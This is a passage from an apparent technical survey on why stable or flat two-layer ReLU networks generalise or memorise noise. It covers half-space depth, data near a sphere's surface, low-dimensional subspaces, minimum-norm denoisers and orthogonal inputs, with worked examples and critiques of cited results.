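In a filled ball, a stable network can memorise noise with units that are active only on thin caps at the surface. The harm depends on how much of the data lies near the surface. In October 2025, Liang and colleagues studied a family of distributions that runs from data concentrated at the centre of the ball to data lying entirely on the sphere. A unit whose boundary passes through the middle of the data is active on many inputs at once, so it has to capture a shared feature, while a unit at the edge can be active on just one. As the data move outwards, the guarantees from stability weaken, and they disappear on the sphere.

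### Half-space depth

A ball has an obvious centre and surface, but other datasets need a more general measure of how far inside a point lies. Tukey proposed one in 1975. The half-space depth of a point x is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through x, counting points on the hyperplane itself:

depth(x) = minimum over all directions u of P(u·X ≥ u·x).

Take six points in the plane, four at (±0.6, ±0.8) and two at (±0.3, 0).

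- Each of the four outer points has depth 1/6, because a line through it can leave all the others on one side.
- The point (0.3, 0) has depth 1/3. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0.3 passes through it with only (0.6, 0.8) beyond. No line can do better, because the point lies inside the rectangle that the outer points form.
- The origin is not a data point, but it has depth 1/2. The six points form three opposite pairs, and any closed half-plane whose edge passes through the origin contains at least one point of each pair.
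- Any point outside the rectangle has depth 0.

If the two inner points move out to (±1, 0), all six points lie on a circle and each has depth 1/6. The origin keeps its depth of 1/2, but no data lie near it.

On a line, the median of any continuous distribution has depth 1/2. In several dimensions, some distributions have no point of depth 1/2, and *Some intriguing properties of Tukey's half-space depth* (2012) characterises the distributions that do. The points with depth at least T form the T-deep region. These regions are convex, and each contains those for larger T (*Multivariate and functional classification using depth and distance*, 2015).

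### A deep region and a shallow one

The proof for the ball divided the ball into a core and a shell. Liang and colleagues extended the argument to other distributions by dividing the data at a depth T instead.

Suppose a unit's boundary misses the deep region. Because the region is convex, it lies entirely on one side of the boundary, so the unit adds no bend there.

If the boundary crosses the deep region, it passes through a point of depth at least T, so the unit is active on at least a share T of the data and stability penalises it strongly. Let g_min(T) be the smallest value of the weight function g over all hyperplanes that cross the region, and let A be the limit that stability places on the weighted variation norm. The coefficients of all the crossing units then add up to at most A/g_min(T). The network's ordinary variation norm is therefore bounded inside the deep region, and the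 known guarantees for small-weight solutions apply there.

In the shallow region, stability may hardly limit bending at all. The proof assumes the largest error that bounded labels and outputs allow, and multiplies it by the probability that an input falls there. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the generalisation gap of every stable network is then at most

P(X is in the shallow region) + g_min(T)^(−d/(2d+3)) · n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6)).

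Raising the cut-off T increases the first term and reduces the second. The best T makes the two terms about equal, as with the thickness of the shell in the ball, unless sampling error in g rules out that value.

Liang and colleagues use the bound to support their idea of data shatterability, which describes how easily a stable network can split a given dataset into many small groups. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a classical measure from learning theory, is instead the size of the largest set of points that a model can split in every possible way.

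### Moving the mass outwards

For a distribution that looks the same in every direction, depth depends only on the distance from the centre, so choosing T amounts to choosing a radius 1 − ε. Liang and colleagues drew directions uniformly and distances so that

P(distance from the centre > 1 − ε) = ε^α.

With α = 1 the distance is uniform between 0 and 1. Smaller values of α move the data towards the surface, and larger values move them towards the centre.

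The weight function follows from the same calculation as for the uniform ball, with a different activation rate. To fall in a cap of height h, an input has to lie within h of the surface, which has probability h^α. Its direction also has to fall in a patch of width about √h on the sphere, which has probability of order h^((d−1)/2). The activation rate is therefore of order h^(α+(d−1)/2). Squaring it and multiplying by h, as before, gives

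g of order h^(d+2α).

The two terms of the bound become ε^α and ε^(−d(d+2α)/(2d+3)) · n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6)). Setting them equal gives a gap of order

n^(−α(d+3)/(2(d²+4αd+3α))).

With α = 1 this simplifies to n^(−1/(2d+2)), exactly the rate for the uniform ball. But the proof allows this choice of ε only for α of at least 3d/(2d − 3), which is always more than 1.5. The reason is that stability depends on the g of the actual training set, which can differ from the g of the distribution by an amount of order n^(−1/2). If g at the cut-off is smaller than this error, the training set's g could be close to zero there, and the bound on the coefficients fails. The shell must therefore be thick enough that ε^(d+2α) exceeds n^(−1/2). For smaller α this condition determines ε, and the rate becomes

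n^(−α/(2d+4α)).

At α = 1 the exponent is 1/(2d + 4), slightly worse than the 1/(2d + 2) that Liang and colleagues proved for the ball. The two distributions behave alike near the surface, since the mass of a thin shell is proportional to its thickness in both. The exponents differ because the earlier proof used the distribution's g throughout and so did not have to allow for sampling error.

The lower bound uses the same construction as in the ball, with one tall unit on each of many separate caps. A cap of width ε and height ε² now holds a share of the data of order ε^(d−1+2α). Choosing ε so that the average cap contains about one input gives an error of order

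n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)).

The table shows what these rates mean in five dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| α | Data in the outer tenth of the radius | Data needed to halve the gap, lower-bound rate | Data needed to halve the gap, upper-bound rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 2.1 million times | 2 × 10³¹ times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 203 times | 170 billion times |
| 1 | 10% | 8 times | 16,384 times |
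| 1.5 | 3% | 5 times | 1,625 times |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.6 times | 128 times |

Both rates improve as α grows, but their exponents stay far apart, so the two bounds that Liang and colleagues call matching agree only in direction. Much of the looseness probably lies in the upper bound, which relies on a single cut-off. The proof applies the smallest penalty in the deep region to every unit inside the cut-off and the worst possible error to every input outside it. With a million examples, d = 5 and α = 1, this worst-case error applies to the outer 37% of the radius, whereas the functions in the lower bound are badly behaved only in the outer 1%.

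The lower bound is limited too, because it does not directly show that stable networks can be this bad. It covers all networks whose outputs and weighted norm are at most 1. Stability limits the weighted norm, but a small weighted norm does not imply stability.

For any fixed α, both exponents go to zero as the dimension grows, so pulling the data inwards by a fixed amount does not remove the curse of dimensionality. If α grows in proportion to d, the exponents stay away from zero. With α = d, for example, they approach 1/10 and 2/3. But the average distance from the centre is then only 1/(d + 1), so nearly all the data are close to the centre of the ball.

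### Fitting any labels on a sphere

As α goes to zero, the data end up on the sphere itself. A plane can then separate any single input from the rest, because a sphere curves away from each of its points in every direction. Liang and colleagues used this to build a flat network that fits any labels.

Suppose the n inputs are distinct and have length one, and the labels lie between −D and D. For each example k with a non-zero label, let ρ be the largest value of xᵢ·x_k among the other inputs. This is less than 1, so we can choose a number b between ρ and 1 and add the unit

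(y_k/(1 − b)) · max(0, x_k·x − b).

The unit outputs y_k at x_k. It outputs zero at every other training input, because x_k·x is at most ρ there. The sum of these units fits every label exactly and uses at most n units.

To make the network flat, rescale each unit so that its output weight is 1 or −1. Consider the derivatives of the output at x_k with respect to that unit's parameters. Those for the input weights form a vector of length 1, the one for the bias has size 1, and the one for the output weight is |y_k|. The squares add up to 2 + y_k², which is at most D² + 2. No other example activates this unit, so the gradients at different examples overlap only in the output bias, whose derivative is always 1. At an exact fit, the Hessian is the average of the products ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. The unit-specific parts contribute at most (D² + 2)/n to its largest eigenvalue and the shared output bias contributes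 at most 1, so

sharpness ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n.

For the six points on the circle, the nearest neighbours all have xᵢ·x_k = 0.6. With b = 0.8, the units are ±5·max(0, x_k·x − 0.8) for labels of ±1. After rescaling, the sharpness is exactly 1.5 for all 64 labellings, so they are all stable for step sizes up to 4/3. In the original arrangement, no single unit can isolate (0.3, 0), because every line through that point has another data point on or beyond the line.

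The bound does not depend on how close together the inputs are. When inputs are close together, b must be close to 1 and the coefficient 1/(1 − b) is very large, but the weight function shrinks by the same factor. The weighted norm of the whole network is at most √2·D/n, so it tends to zero as the dataset grows, whatever the labels.

The output bias alone gives every exact fit a sharpness of at least 1. With 2,000 examples and labels no larger than 3, the constructed network has a sharpness of at most 1.0055, so it is stable at nearly every step size at which any exact fit can be stable. When the data lie on a line, by contrast, gradient descent can settle at an exact fit to pure noise only if the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller.

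The network also predicts badly. We can set every b so close to 1 that the network outputs zero at almost every new input, without changing the sharpness bound. Stability alone therefore cannot guarantee generalisation for every distribution of inputs, and any useful guarantee has to include an assumption about where the data lie.

Gaussian inputs in many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they behave much like points on a sphere. This helps explain why, in the experiments by Nacson and colleagues, gradient descent could fit random labels on 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs even with large steps.

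Such networks exist, but training may not find them. Liang and colleagues argue informally that it might. The gradient for a unit's input weights is a sum over the examples on which the unit is active. If the unit's boundary drifts outwards until the unit is active on only a few examples, and the network then fits those, the gradient almost vanishes and nothing pulls the boundary back.

They also trained a network with 1,024 units on 2,000 points from a sphere in 50 dimensions, with labels from a quadratic function plus noise of variance 1. The network fitted the noisy labels within the first 2,000 of 10,000 training steps. Its final mean squared error against the noiseless function was 1.02, so it had fitted essentially all the noise. Most units were active on less than 10% of the inputs, and many of these had large coefficients.

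The trained network only loosely resembles Liang and colleagues' construction, although they take this as evidence that gradient descent finds it. The network has 1,024 units, too few for each of the 2,000 examples to have its own. In 50 dimensions, a unit whose boundary is only 0.18 from the centre is already active on just 10% of the sphere. The sharpness also stayed around 5, the stability threshold for a step size of 0.4, which is far above the value near 1 that the construction achieves.

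The same reasoning suggests an explanation for mixup, a training method that adds weighted averages of pairs of inputs, with their labels averaged in the same way. An average of two points on a sphere lies inside it, so mixup adds data where there was none. A unit that isolates one input would then fit many of the averaged examples badly. Liang and colleagues propose this interpretation but do not test it.

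### Without hidden biases

The construction depends on the hidden biases, which let a boundary move out to the edge of the data. Without them, every boundary passes through the centre. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the centre has depth 1/2, so every unit is active on about half of the examples when there are many more examples than dimensions.

The weight function is then nearly the same for every unit. In 50 dimensions it is about 0.028, which is small but does not shrink as n grows. Limiting the weighted norm therefore also limits the ordinary variation norm, and the small-weight guarantee of about n^(−1/4) applies again. Liang and colleagues state this rate without a detailed proof and note that it is compatible with Wu and Su's 2023 results.

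Without biases, the network can also represent fewer functions. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is always a linear function of x. On the six-point circle, such a network cannot label the three points on the right 1 and the three on the left −1. That labelling would make f(x) − f(−x) equal 2 at each of the three points on the right. But (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) add up to 1.2 times (1, 0), so linearity would require 2 + 2 to equal 1.2 × 2. The better guarantee therefore applies to a smaller set of functions, which may not include a good approximation to the true one.

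### Tests of the prediction

Liang and colleagues tested the radial family in five dimensions with α equal to 0.1, 0.3, 1.5 and 5. They trained networks of 1,000 units for 20,000 steps, with a step size of 0.4, on noisy labels from a known function. To see how much of the noise the networks had fitted, they measured the mean squared error against the noiseless function at the training inputs and averaged it over six random seeds.

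The error fell faster with n when α was larger. Both bounds predict this, so the result does not show which is closer to the true rate. The measured error also involves no new inputs, so it is not the generalisation gap.

Another experiment compared images at different depths within a single dataset, using 30,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with noisy labels generated by a fixed network. After 5,000 training steps, the deeper images had smaller errors, while some of the shallow ones had very large errors. This supports the division into a deep and a shallow region on data that are not symmetric.

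### Depth as a single number

Liang and colleagues propose a depth index for comparing whole datasets. They plot the share of the data with depth at least T, for T from 0 to 1/2, and take the reciprocal of the area under the curve. If no input is deeper than 1/2, that area equals the average depth, so the index is one divided by the average depth. The index is 4.5 for the six points and rises to 6 when the inner two move out to the circle. For a continuous distribution on a sphere, every input has depth zero and the index is infinite, which fits the result that a stable network can memorise any labels there.

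Within the radial family, the index also gives the right order. In five dimensions, it is about 41, 18, 9.7 and 8.5 for α equal to 0.1, 0.3, 1.5 and 5.

The index is less reliable for comparing different families, even when both are symmetric. For the uniform ball it is exactly 2^(d+1), or 64 in five dimensions, compared with 41 for α = 0.1, so it ranks the ball as easier to shatter. The proved rates give the opposite order, because even the lower bound for α = 0.1 goes to zero more slowly than the upper bound for the ball. The two disagree because the rates depend on how much data lies close to the surface, while the index uses an average, which a few central inputs can dominate. With α = 0.1, about 7% of the data lie within half the radius, compared with 3% in the ball, and these inputs greatly raise the average depth.

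Depth also does not depend on distances. *Multivariate and functional classification using depth and distance* notes that depth does not change when the data are stretched or shifted. Shrinking all the inputs tenfold therefore leaves the index unchanged, although it cuts the weight function to a tenth or less. On a line, the index is 4 for every continuous distribution, so it cannot show how input density affects bending.

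Liang and colleagues present the index mainly as a proxy for distributions that look the same in every direction. They say it can overstate the difficulty of data with low-dimensional structure. For example, twenty lines through the origin in independent directions have a higher index (80) than the five-dimensional ball, although stable networks have a better guarantee on the lines. Depth is also slow to compute exactly in high dimensions, and *Approximate Calculation of Tukey's Depth and Median With High-dimensional Data* (2018) approximates it using balls instead of half-spaces.

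## Data on low-dimensional subspaces

Inputs with many coordinates may lie on just a few lines or planes. The generalisation guarantee for stable networks then has a rate that depends on the dimension of those lines or planes, not on the number of coordinates. Labels may also depend on only a few directions of the input. This too makes learning easier in principle, but flat solutions do not always benefit from it.

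### The part of the weights that affects the data

Suppose all the inputs lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace V of a d-dimensional space. A unit's weight vector w is the sum of its projection onto V and a component perpendicular to V. The perpendicular component has zero dot product with every input, so w affects the unit's output on the data only through its projection.

The remainder does not affect the stability penalty either. For the two inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weight function is g(u, t) = 0.35·(|u₁| − |t|). A unit with coefficient 10, direction (0.6, 0.8) and a kink through the origin adds 10 × 0.21 = 2.1 to the weighted norm. Removing the vertical part of its weights reduces the coefficient to 6 and raises g to 0.35, so the product is still 2.1. Liang and colleagues use this projection to replace the network with one that has m input coordinates, so the guarantees for m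 dimensions apply.

If the plane containing the data does not pass through the origin, the part of w perpendicular to the plane adds the same constant to w·x at every input. This constant acts as a change in the bias b, so the unit still has only m effective directions.

The remainder does affect the network's output on new inputs that lie off V. The gradient for w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent leaves the remainder at its random starting value. Weight decay would shrink it by a fixed factor at every step. This problem does not affect the guarantees because they cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

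When the data lie on several subspaces, the analysis has to treat each subspace separately, because their combined span can have many more dimensions than any one of them. For example, twenty lines in independent directions span 20 dimensions, although each line has only one.

### A few lines in space

On a line through the origin in direction e, every input has the form s·e for some number s, and a unit computes max(0, (w·e)s − b). The unit's hyperplane crosses the line at s = b/(w·e), unless the two are parallel. The network is therefore a function of one variable on each line, and each unit adds at most one knot to it.

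For example, suppose the data lie on the three coordinate axes of three-dimensional space, spread evenly from −1 to 1 on each. A unit with w = (1, 0.5, 0.2) and b = 0.4 has its knots at 0.4 on the first axis, 0.8 on the second and 2 on the third, which is beyond the data. It is active on 30% of the first axis, 10% of the second and none of the third, which is about 13% of the data overall.

A single unit can isolate any input on a sphere, meaning that it is active at that input and no other. If the inputs lie on a line instead, a unit that is active at one input is also active at every input on one side of it, so a unit can isolate only an input at either end. For data on 20 lines, single units can therefore isolate at most 40 inputs, regardless of the total number of inputs or the dimension of the space.

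Spreading the data over several lines weakens the penalty on kinks. With J orthogonal lines holding equal shares of the data, a unit can be active on one line and zero on the others. Its activation rate is 1/J of what it would be if that line held all the data. The weight g contains the square of the activation rate, so it falls by a factor of J². For 20 lines, a kink near the centre of a line has a weight of about 0.00035, compared with 0.14 for a single line. But this factor of 400 does not grow with the number of examples or coordinates. In a 50-dimensional ball, by contrast, g falls like (1 − |t|)^52 towards the surface.

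### The guarantee for mixtures

Liang and colleagues proved a general version for data drawn from J components, each uniform on a unit ball in its own m-dimensional subspace. If labels and outputs are bounded, the generalisation gap of every stable network is at most of order

J^(4/m) · n^(−1/(2m+4)) + J/√n,

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the step size and on the largest label or output.

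The proof extends the calculation for lines. Let p be the share of the data in one component, and let g′ be the weight function computed from that component alone. The weight function of the whole dataset is at least p²g′/√2. If stability limits the network's weighted norm to A, its norm weighted by g′ is at most √2·A/p². The result for an m-dimensional ball then bounds the gap on that component, which contains about pn examples. Averaging over the components gives the first term of the bound. The second term accounts for chance differences between each component's true share and its share of the sample.

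At this rate, halving the gap takes 64 times as much data on lines and 256 times as much on planes, for any d. In a 50-dimensional ball, it takes at least 47 million times as much. Based on the exponents of this rate and the lower bound for the ball, stable networks provably have a better rate on the mixture than on the ball when d exceeds 4m + 7, which for lines means d is at least 12.

The constants are less satisfactory. For lines (m = 1), the proof by Liang and colleagues gives a factor of J^(5/12), or about 3.5 for 20 lines. To keep the formula short, they state the theorem with the looser factor J^(4/m), which would be 160,000 in the same case. A more serious problem is that the theorem's hidden constant may depend on d. For a single linear subspace, the projection moves the problem into m dimensions, so the constant should depend only on m, but the theorem does not state this. If the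 constant grew exponentially with d, the good exponent would help only for unrealistically large datasets.

The proof also requires each component's share of the data to be well above 1/√n, since otherwise the sample might contain almost no inputs from that component. There is no matching lower bound for mixtures, so the true rate may be better.

### Twenty lines against a sphere

To test the exponent, Liang and colleagues placed 20 lines in spaces with 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions. They trained the networks as in their tests with radial distributions and measured how fast the error fell as n grew. On a log-log plot, the slope was nearly the same in all four spaces. This supports a rate that does not depend on d, but the slope does not measure the constant in front of the rate.

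They also repeated their experiment with data on 20 lines instead of the 50-dimensional sphere, keeping the sample size of 2,000, the quadratic target function, the noise variance of 1 and the initial parameters. The sharpness again hovered around the stability threshold. The final error was 1.02 on the sphere, about the variance of the noise, and 0.07 on the lines.

The error of 0.07 can be compared roughly with that of a least-squares fit, which picks up a share p/n of the noise on average when it has p free parameters. If all of the error came from noise, it would correspond to about 140 parameters, or seven per line. The quadratic function needs at most 41 parameters on these lines, one for the shared value at the origin and two more for each line. So the network fitted some noise, but very little compared with what its width allows.

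With data on the lines, many units were active on 10% to 40% of the inputs and had moderate coefficients, whereas data on the sphere had produced rarely active units with large coefficients. Liang and colleagues connect this to earlier pruning experiments, in which deleting rarely active units and retraining the network sometimes improved its accuracy on new data.

As in the tests with radial distributions, both experiments measured the error at the training inputs, not the generalisation gap.

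### Handwritten digits against Gaussian inputs

Real images do not lie exactly on a few subspaces, so Liang and colleagues tested whether approximate structure also helps. They compared 30,000 MNIST images with 30,000 Gaussian inputs, both with 784 coordinates. They labeled both datasets with a fixed two-layer network, again with noise of variance 1. The trained networks had 512 units and about 402,000 parameters, far more than the number of examples.

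On the Gaussian inputs, the network fitted the noisy labels within a few hundred steps. On MNIST, the error against the noiseless function fell, stayed well below the noise level for thousands of steps, and then slowly began to rise.

Since only the inputs changed, the experiment shows that their distribution can greatly delay memorisation. It is weaker evidence that stability causes the delay, because two other properties of MNIST could also slow memorisation. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 9, whereas a Gaussian input in 784 dimensions has a length of about 28. Longer inputs produce larger gradients, which speed up training at the same step size. MNIST pixels are also strongly correlated, and gradient descent is slow to fit patterns along directions in which the inputs barely vary, even in the kernel regime.

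The error on MNIST rose after thousands of steps, which suggests that slow optimisation explains at least part of the early resistance to overfitting. The stability theorem limits which functions a network can settle at, however long it trains, so if that limit were what prevented overfitting, the error should have stayed low.

### Kernel methods on the same data

Kernel methods can also adapt to low-dimensional inputs. Suppose a very wide network starts with Gaussian input weights. The projection of a Gaussian vector onto an m-dimensional subspace is a Gaussian vector with m coordinates, so for inputs on that subspace the tangent kernel is the same as for a network with m inputs. Many initialisations divide the variance of the weights by d, which makes the projections shorter relative to the biases, but the result is still a kernel for m-dimensional inputs. If the data lie on several lines,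 the kernel on each line is a kernel for functions of one variable.

In the kernel regime, however, this does not prevent the network from fitting noise. The step size must be so small that the stability limit excludes almost nothing, and training to zero loss fits every noisy label on the lines, as it does elsewhere. Avoiding overfitting requires early stopping or an explicit penalty.

The difference between kernels and trained features is larger when the inputs are only approximately low-dimensional. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) studies a model in which the labels depend on a few signal directions and the inputs also vary in many irrelevant ones. If the inputs vary much more along the signal directions, kernel methods suffer less from the curse of dimensionality. Adding noise to the inputs quickly makes kernel methods worse, while neural networks lose some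 accuracy but still perform much better. A kernel's features are fixed, and how strongly they respond to a direction depends on how much the inputs vary along it, whether or not it affects the labels. Training a network's input weights can turn its units towards the directions that affect the labels.

The advantage can remain even when the inputs vary equally in every direction. For example, each input might be a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, with the product of the first two as its label. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) cite a proof that the tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn this rule. They prove that on the order of d log d examples are enough for the flattest two-layer ReLU networks without hidden biases. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about a million examples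 for the kernel and 7,000 for the networks.

Here, the "flattest" networks are those with the smallest trace of the Hessian (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) among the networks that fit every label. This is a stricter condition than stability, which only requires the largest eigenvalue to be below 2/η.

### Labels that depend on a few directions

The hypercube rule is a special case of a multi-index model, in which the label is a function of a few projections of the input, possibly with noise. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) studied such labels with Gaussian inputs, as many examples as dimensions, and two-layer networks without hidden biases. Their results cover ReLU and several other activations.

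Let a be the coefficient of a ReLU unit after its input weights are scaled to length one. If the unit's direction does not depend on the sample, the unit is active on about half of the Gaussian inputs and, after the best possible rescaling, adds about √d·|a| to the trace. The trace is then about √d times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so a flat network has small coefficients.

Vardhan and colleagues proved that misaligned networks, whose units point away from the few relevant directions, are far from the flattest. The outputs of these units are almost unrelated to the labels, so fitting n labels with them is like fitting n random numbers and takes coefficients whose total size is of order √n. Aligned units can fit the labels with a total of order 1. For ReLU, the trace of a misaligned network is therefore at least of order √n times the smallest possible, however its units are rescaled.

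They also proved a positive result for labels that are a sum of functions, each depending on one projection. The result assumes that the network has at least 2n units and that a small network of the same kind can match the true function almost perfectly. Interpolators that are flattest up to a constant factor then have a loss close to the best possible, and the excess loss shrinks as a power of n.

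The limit on noise is very strict. For a network of width m trained on n examples, the standard deviation of the noise has to be of lower order than 1/√(mn). With 1,000 examples and 2,000 units, that is below about 0.0007, ignoring constants, whereas Liang and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1. Vardhan and colleagues explain that larger noise gives the labels a component unrelated to any unit's output, which makes every interpolator as sharp as the bad ones.

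To test the link between flatness and generalization numerically, Vardhan and colleagues drew random input weights for 5,000 units with a chosen correlation to the relevant directions. They then computed the flattest output weights that fit 500 examples in 100 dimensions. When the labels were a sum of five functions, flatter solutions had lower losses on new data for every activation they tried. With a single relevant direction, the link held for leaky ReLU and quadratic units but failed for plain ReLU. It also failed for a target that two-layer networks cannot approximate well. None of these networks were trained by gradient descent, and the paper does not show that any training algorithm reaches the flattest interpolators.

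### Flattest networks that memorise

Wen and colleagues proved that, once hidden biases are added, some of the flattest networks on the hypercube memorise the training set and misclassify every other input. With 30 coordinates and 100 distinct examples, such a network classifies only 100 of about a billion corners correctly. Other networks with the same trace generalise perfectly, so flatness cannot distinguish networks that generalise from those that memorise.

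Memorising is so flat because it can reach the smallest trace possible for an exact fit. At an exact fit, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient. Consider an example x with label y and a unit that is active there, with output h before multiplication by its output weight v. The unit adds h² + v²(|x|² + 1) to the squared length, which is at least 2|vh|·√(|x|² + 1). The products vh of all the active units must add up to y, so the example contributes at least 2|y|·√(|x|² + 1) in any network that fits it exactly. If every example has its own unit that is zero at all the others, v and h can be balanced separately for each example so that the network reaches this lower bound exactly.

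Private units exist whenever each input is a vertex of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the data. Any set of hypercube corners meets this condition because the corners all lie on a sphere. The construction is therefore closely related to the flat interpolating network that Liang and colleagues built for spherical data.

Training can end at such networks. Wen and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point with higher loss and so favours flat regions. On the hypercube, networks without biases generalised and networks with biases did not. When they added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs for each input, training found networks that generalised, even though some of the flattest networks still memorised. Something other than flatness must have made the difference in that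 case.

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, found similar failures in convex problems, where the loss has a single valley. They constructed a problem in which a perfectly flat minimum generalises badly while a sharp one generalises as well as possible. They also proved that an idealised form of sharpness-aware training can converge to a flat minimum that generalises badly, although ordinary gradient descent generalises well in the same setting. Their loss functions were built for these results and do not correspond to training a network.

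The memorising construction with biases also works for Gaussian inputs, although Vardhan and colleagues argue that both counterexamples depend on discrete inputs. They write that Gaussian inputs are unlikely to all be vertices of their convex hull when there are as many examples as dimensions. This is wrong, because d points in general position in d dimensions form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, and every point is a vertex. If the true function is a single ReLU unit, the memorising network has a trace of about 0.8·√d, lower than the true function's √d.

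When there are as many examples as dimensions, a network can memorise them without biases, because the d inputs are linearly independent and a hyperplane through the origin can separate any one of them from the rest. Private units again give the smallest possible trace. However, about half of these units are active on a new input, and for non-negative labels the average prediction grows at least in proportion to √d.

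The memorising network does not contradict the theorem, because Vardhan and colleagues' formal statement requires every coefficient to be of order 1/m, and this network violates that condition. Their results also hold with high probability for a single network, not for all flattest interpolators at once. They list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because an interpolator's weights always depend on the sample. The claim that all flattest interpolators generalise is therefore false for Gaussian inputs when n = d.

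More data can remove the problem for networks without biases. Once n is well above 2d, a hyperplane through the origin can almost never isolate one Gaussian input from the others. Wen and colleagues' positive result, which needs order d·log d examples, and Vardhan and colleagues' experiments, which use n = 5d, are both in that range. For networks with biases, flatness alone gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes, because high-dimensional Gaussian inputs remain vertices of their convex hull until n is exponentially large in d.

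### Minimum-norm denoisers

Requiring the smallest weights constrains how a network handles subspaces more strictly than requiring flatness does. Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* for denoisers, which must recover a clean training point from a noisy copy. Their network has one hidden layer and a skip connection. Among the networks that denoise perfectly, they studied the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, excluding the biases and the skip connection. They assumed that the noise is small enough that noisy copies of different points don't overlap, and that the network maps a whole ball around each clean point to that point.

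If the clean points lie in a linear subspace, every minimum-norm denoiser first projects its input onto that subspace, and its output lies there too, so it removes all noise perpendicular to the subspace. Gradient descent on clean inputs alone would leave the components of the weights perpendicular to the subspace at their starting values. In denoising, the noisy copies also vary in the perpendicular directions, so the training task determines what the network does in those directions. In practice there are often far fewer noisy copies than dimensions, and the assumption that the copies fill a whole ball around each clean point is then too strong.

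When the points lie on a line, the solution is unique. For example, the clean points could be (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), each surrounded by a ball of radius 0.1. The denoiser then sets the second coordinate to zero and applies a piecewise linear function to the first. This function is flat within 0.1 of each clean point and rises with slope 1.25 between these flat regions. The denoiser maps the input (0.4, 0.3) to (0.375, 0), which is closer to the clean point at the origin.

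When there is little noise, a denoiser that was optimal for the training points alone would send almost every input to the nearest training point and so memorise the dataset. Zeno and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm denoiser has a lower error on new data than this denoiser once the noise is small enough, for one-dimensional data whose density is positive throughout the range of the training points. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) studies minimum-norm networks in diffusion models, which generate images by repeated denoising.

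If the data consist of a clean point at the origin and points on several rays from it, and every pair of rays makes an obtuse angle, the solution is a sum of one-dimensional denoisers, one along each ray. A point on one ray then has a negative projection onto every other ray, so the units for the other rays stay inactive. At most d + 1 rays in d dimensions can satisfy the angle condition. Two full lines through the origin never satisfy it, because some pair of their rays always makes an acute or right angle, so the theorem does not cover the 20 lines in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

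Angles also determine the direction of the kinks when the clean points are the corners of a triangle. Zeno and colleagues proved that if one corner is obtuse, the kinks are perpendicular to the two edges that meet there. They conjecture that if all the corners are acute, the kinks run parallel to the edges, and they proved this for equilateral triangles. Networks trained with weak weight decay and 100 noisy copies of each point showed both patterns. In higher dimensions, a corner of a simplex can form obtuse angles with some pairs of the other corners and acute angles with others, and they offer no conjecture for that case.

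## Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal data

When the inputs are mutually orthogonal, we can analyze a ReLU network's training from start to finish. Random high-dimensional inputs are nearly orthogonal.

### Why random inputs are nearly orthogonal

Two inputs x and x′ with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates are nearly orthogonal when d is large. The squared length x·x is a sum of d positive terms and is close to d. The product x·x′ is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only √d. With 10,000 coordinates, the squared length is about 10,000 and the product is typically about ±100, so more than nine in ten such pairs are within one degree of a right angle.

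Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) state in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* that, for n inputs in d dimensions, with high probability every inner product between two different inputs is at most of order √((log n)/d) times their squared length.

Small inner products between inputs can still add up, because a trained unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of all n inputs. The theorems on nearly orthogonal data therefore usually require the squared length of every input to exceed n times the largest inner product by some constant factor. For Gaussian inputs, the dimension d must grow at least as fast as n² log n. Because of its constants, the condition that Frei and colleagues use requires roughly 80 million coordinates for 100 examples and a typical setting of the network. A dataset with more examples than coordinates can never meet this condition.

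### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose the n inputs have length one and are exactly orthogonal, and the network has no biases, so that f(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). Each unit's outputs on the training set form a vector z of n non-negative numbers. Any such vector is possible, and the shortest weight vector that produces it is Σ zᵢxᵢ, which has the same length as z.

As on a line, rescaling a unit can reduce ½(v² + |w|²) to |v||w|, which here is at least |v||z|. Add up the lists v·z of all units with positive output weights and call the sum p. Call the corresponding sum for the negative units −q. By the triangle inequality, the whole network costs at least |p| + |q|. An exact fit needs p − q = y, so p must be at least yᵢ at every positive label, and q at least |yᵢ| at every negative one. The smallest possible cost is therefore

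½|θ|² = √(sum of yᵢ² over positive labels) + √(sum of yᵢ² over negative labels).

Two units reach it. One points along the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples with positive labels and fits all of those examples, and the other does the same for the examples with negative labels.

For 100 orthogonal inputs of length one, 50 labelled 1 and 50 labelled −1, the formula gives ½|θ|² = 2√50, so the squared parameter norm is about 28. A network with one unit per example has v = ±1 and |w| = 1 in each unit, so its squared norm is 200. Sharing one unit among all examples with the same label gives a smaller norm because the sum of 50 orthogonal vectors of length one has length only √50.

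A linear function also fits these labels, but it needs two opposite units to represent its weight vector and has a squared norm of 40. The two fits differ away from the data. At −xᵢ, where xᵢ has label 1, the linear function gives −1 and the minimum-norm network gives 0. In the kernel regime, a very wide network that starts at zero with Gaussian input weights gives about −0.47 at −xᵢ if nearly all the learning happens in the output weights.

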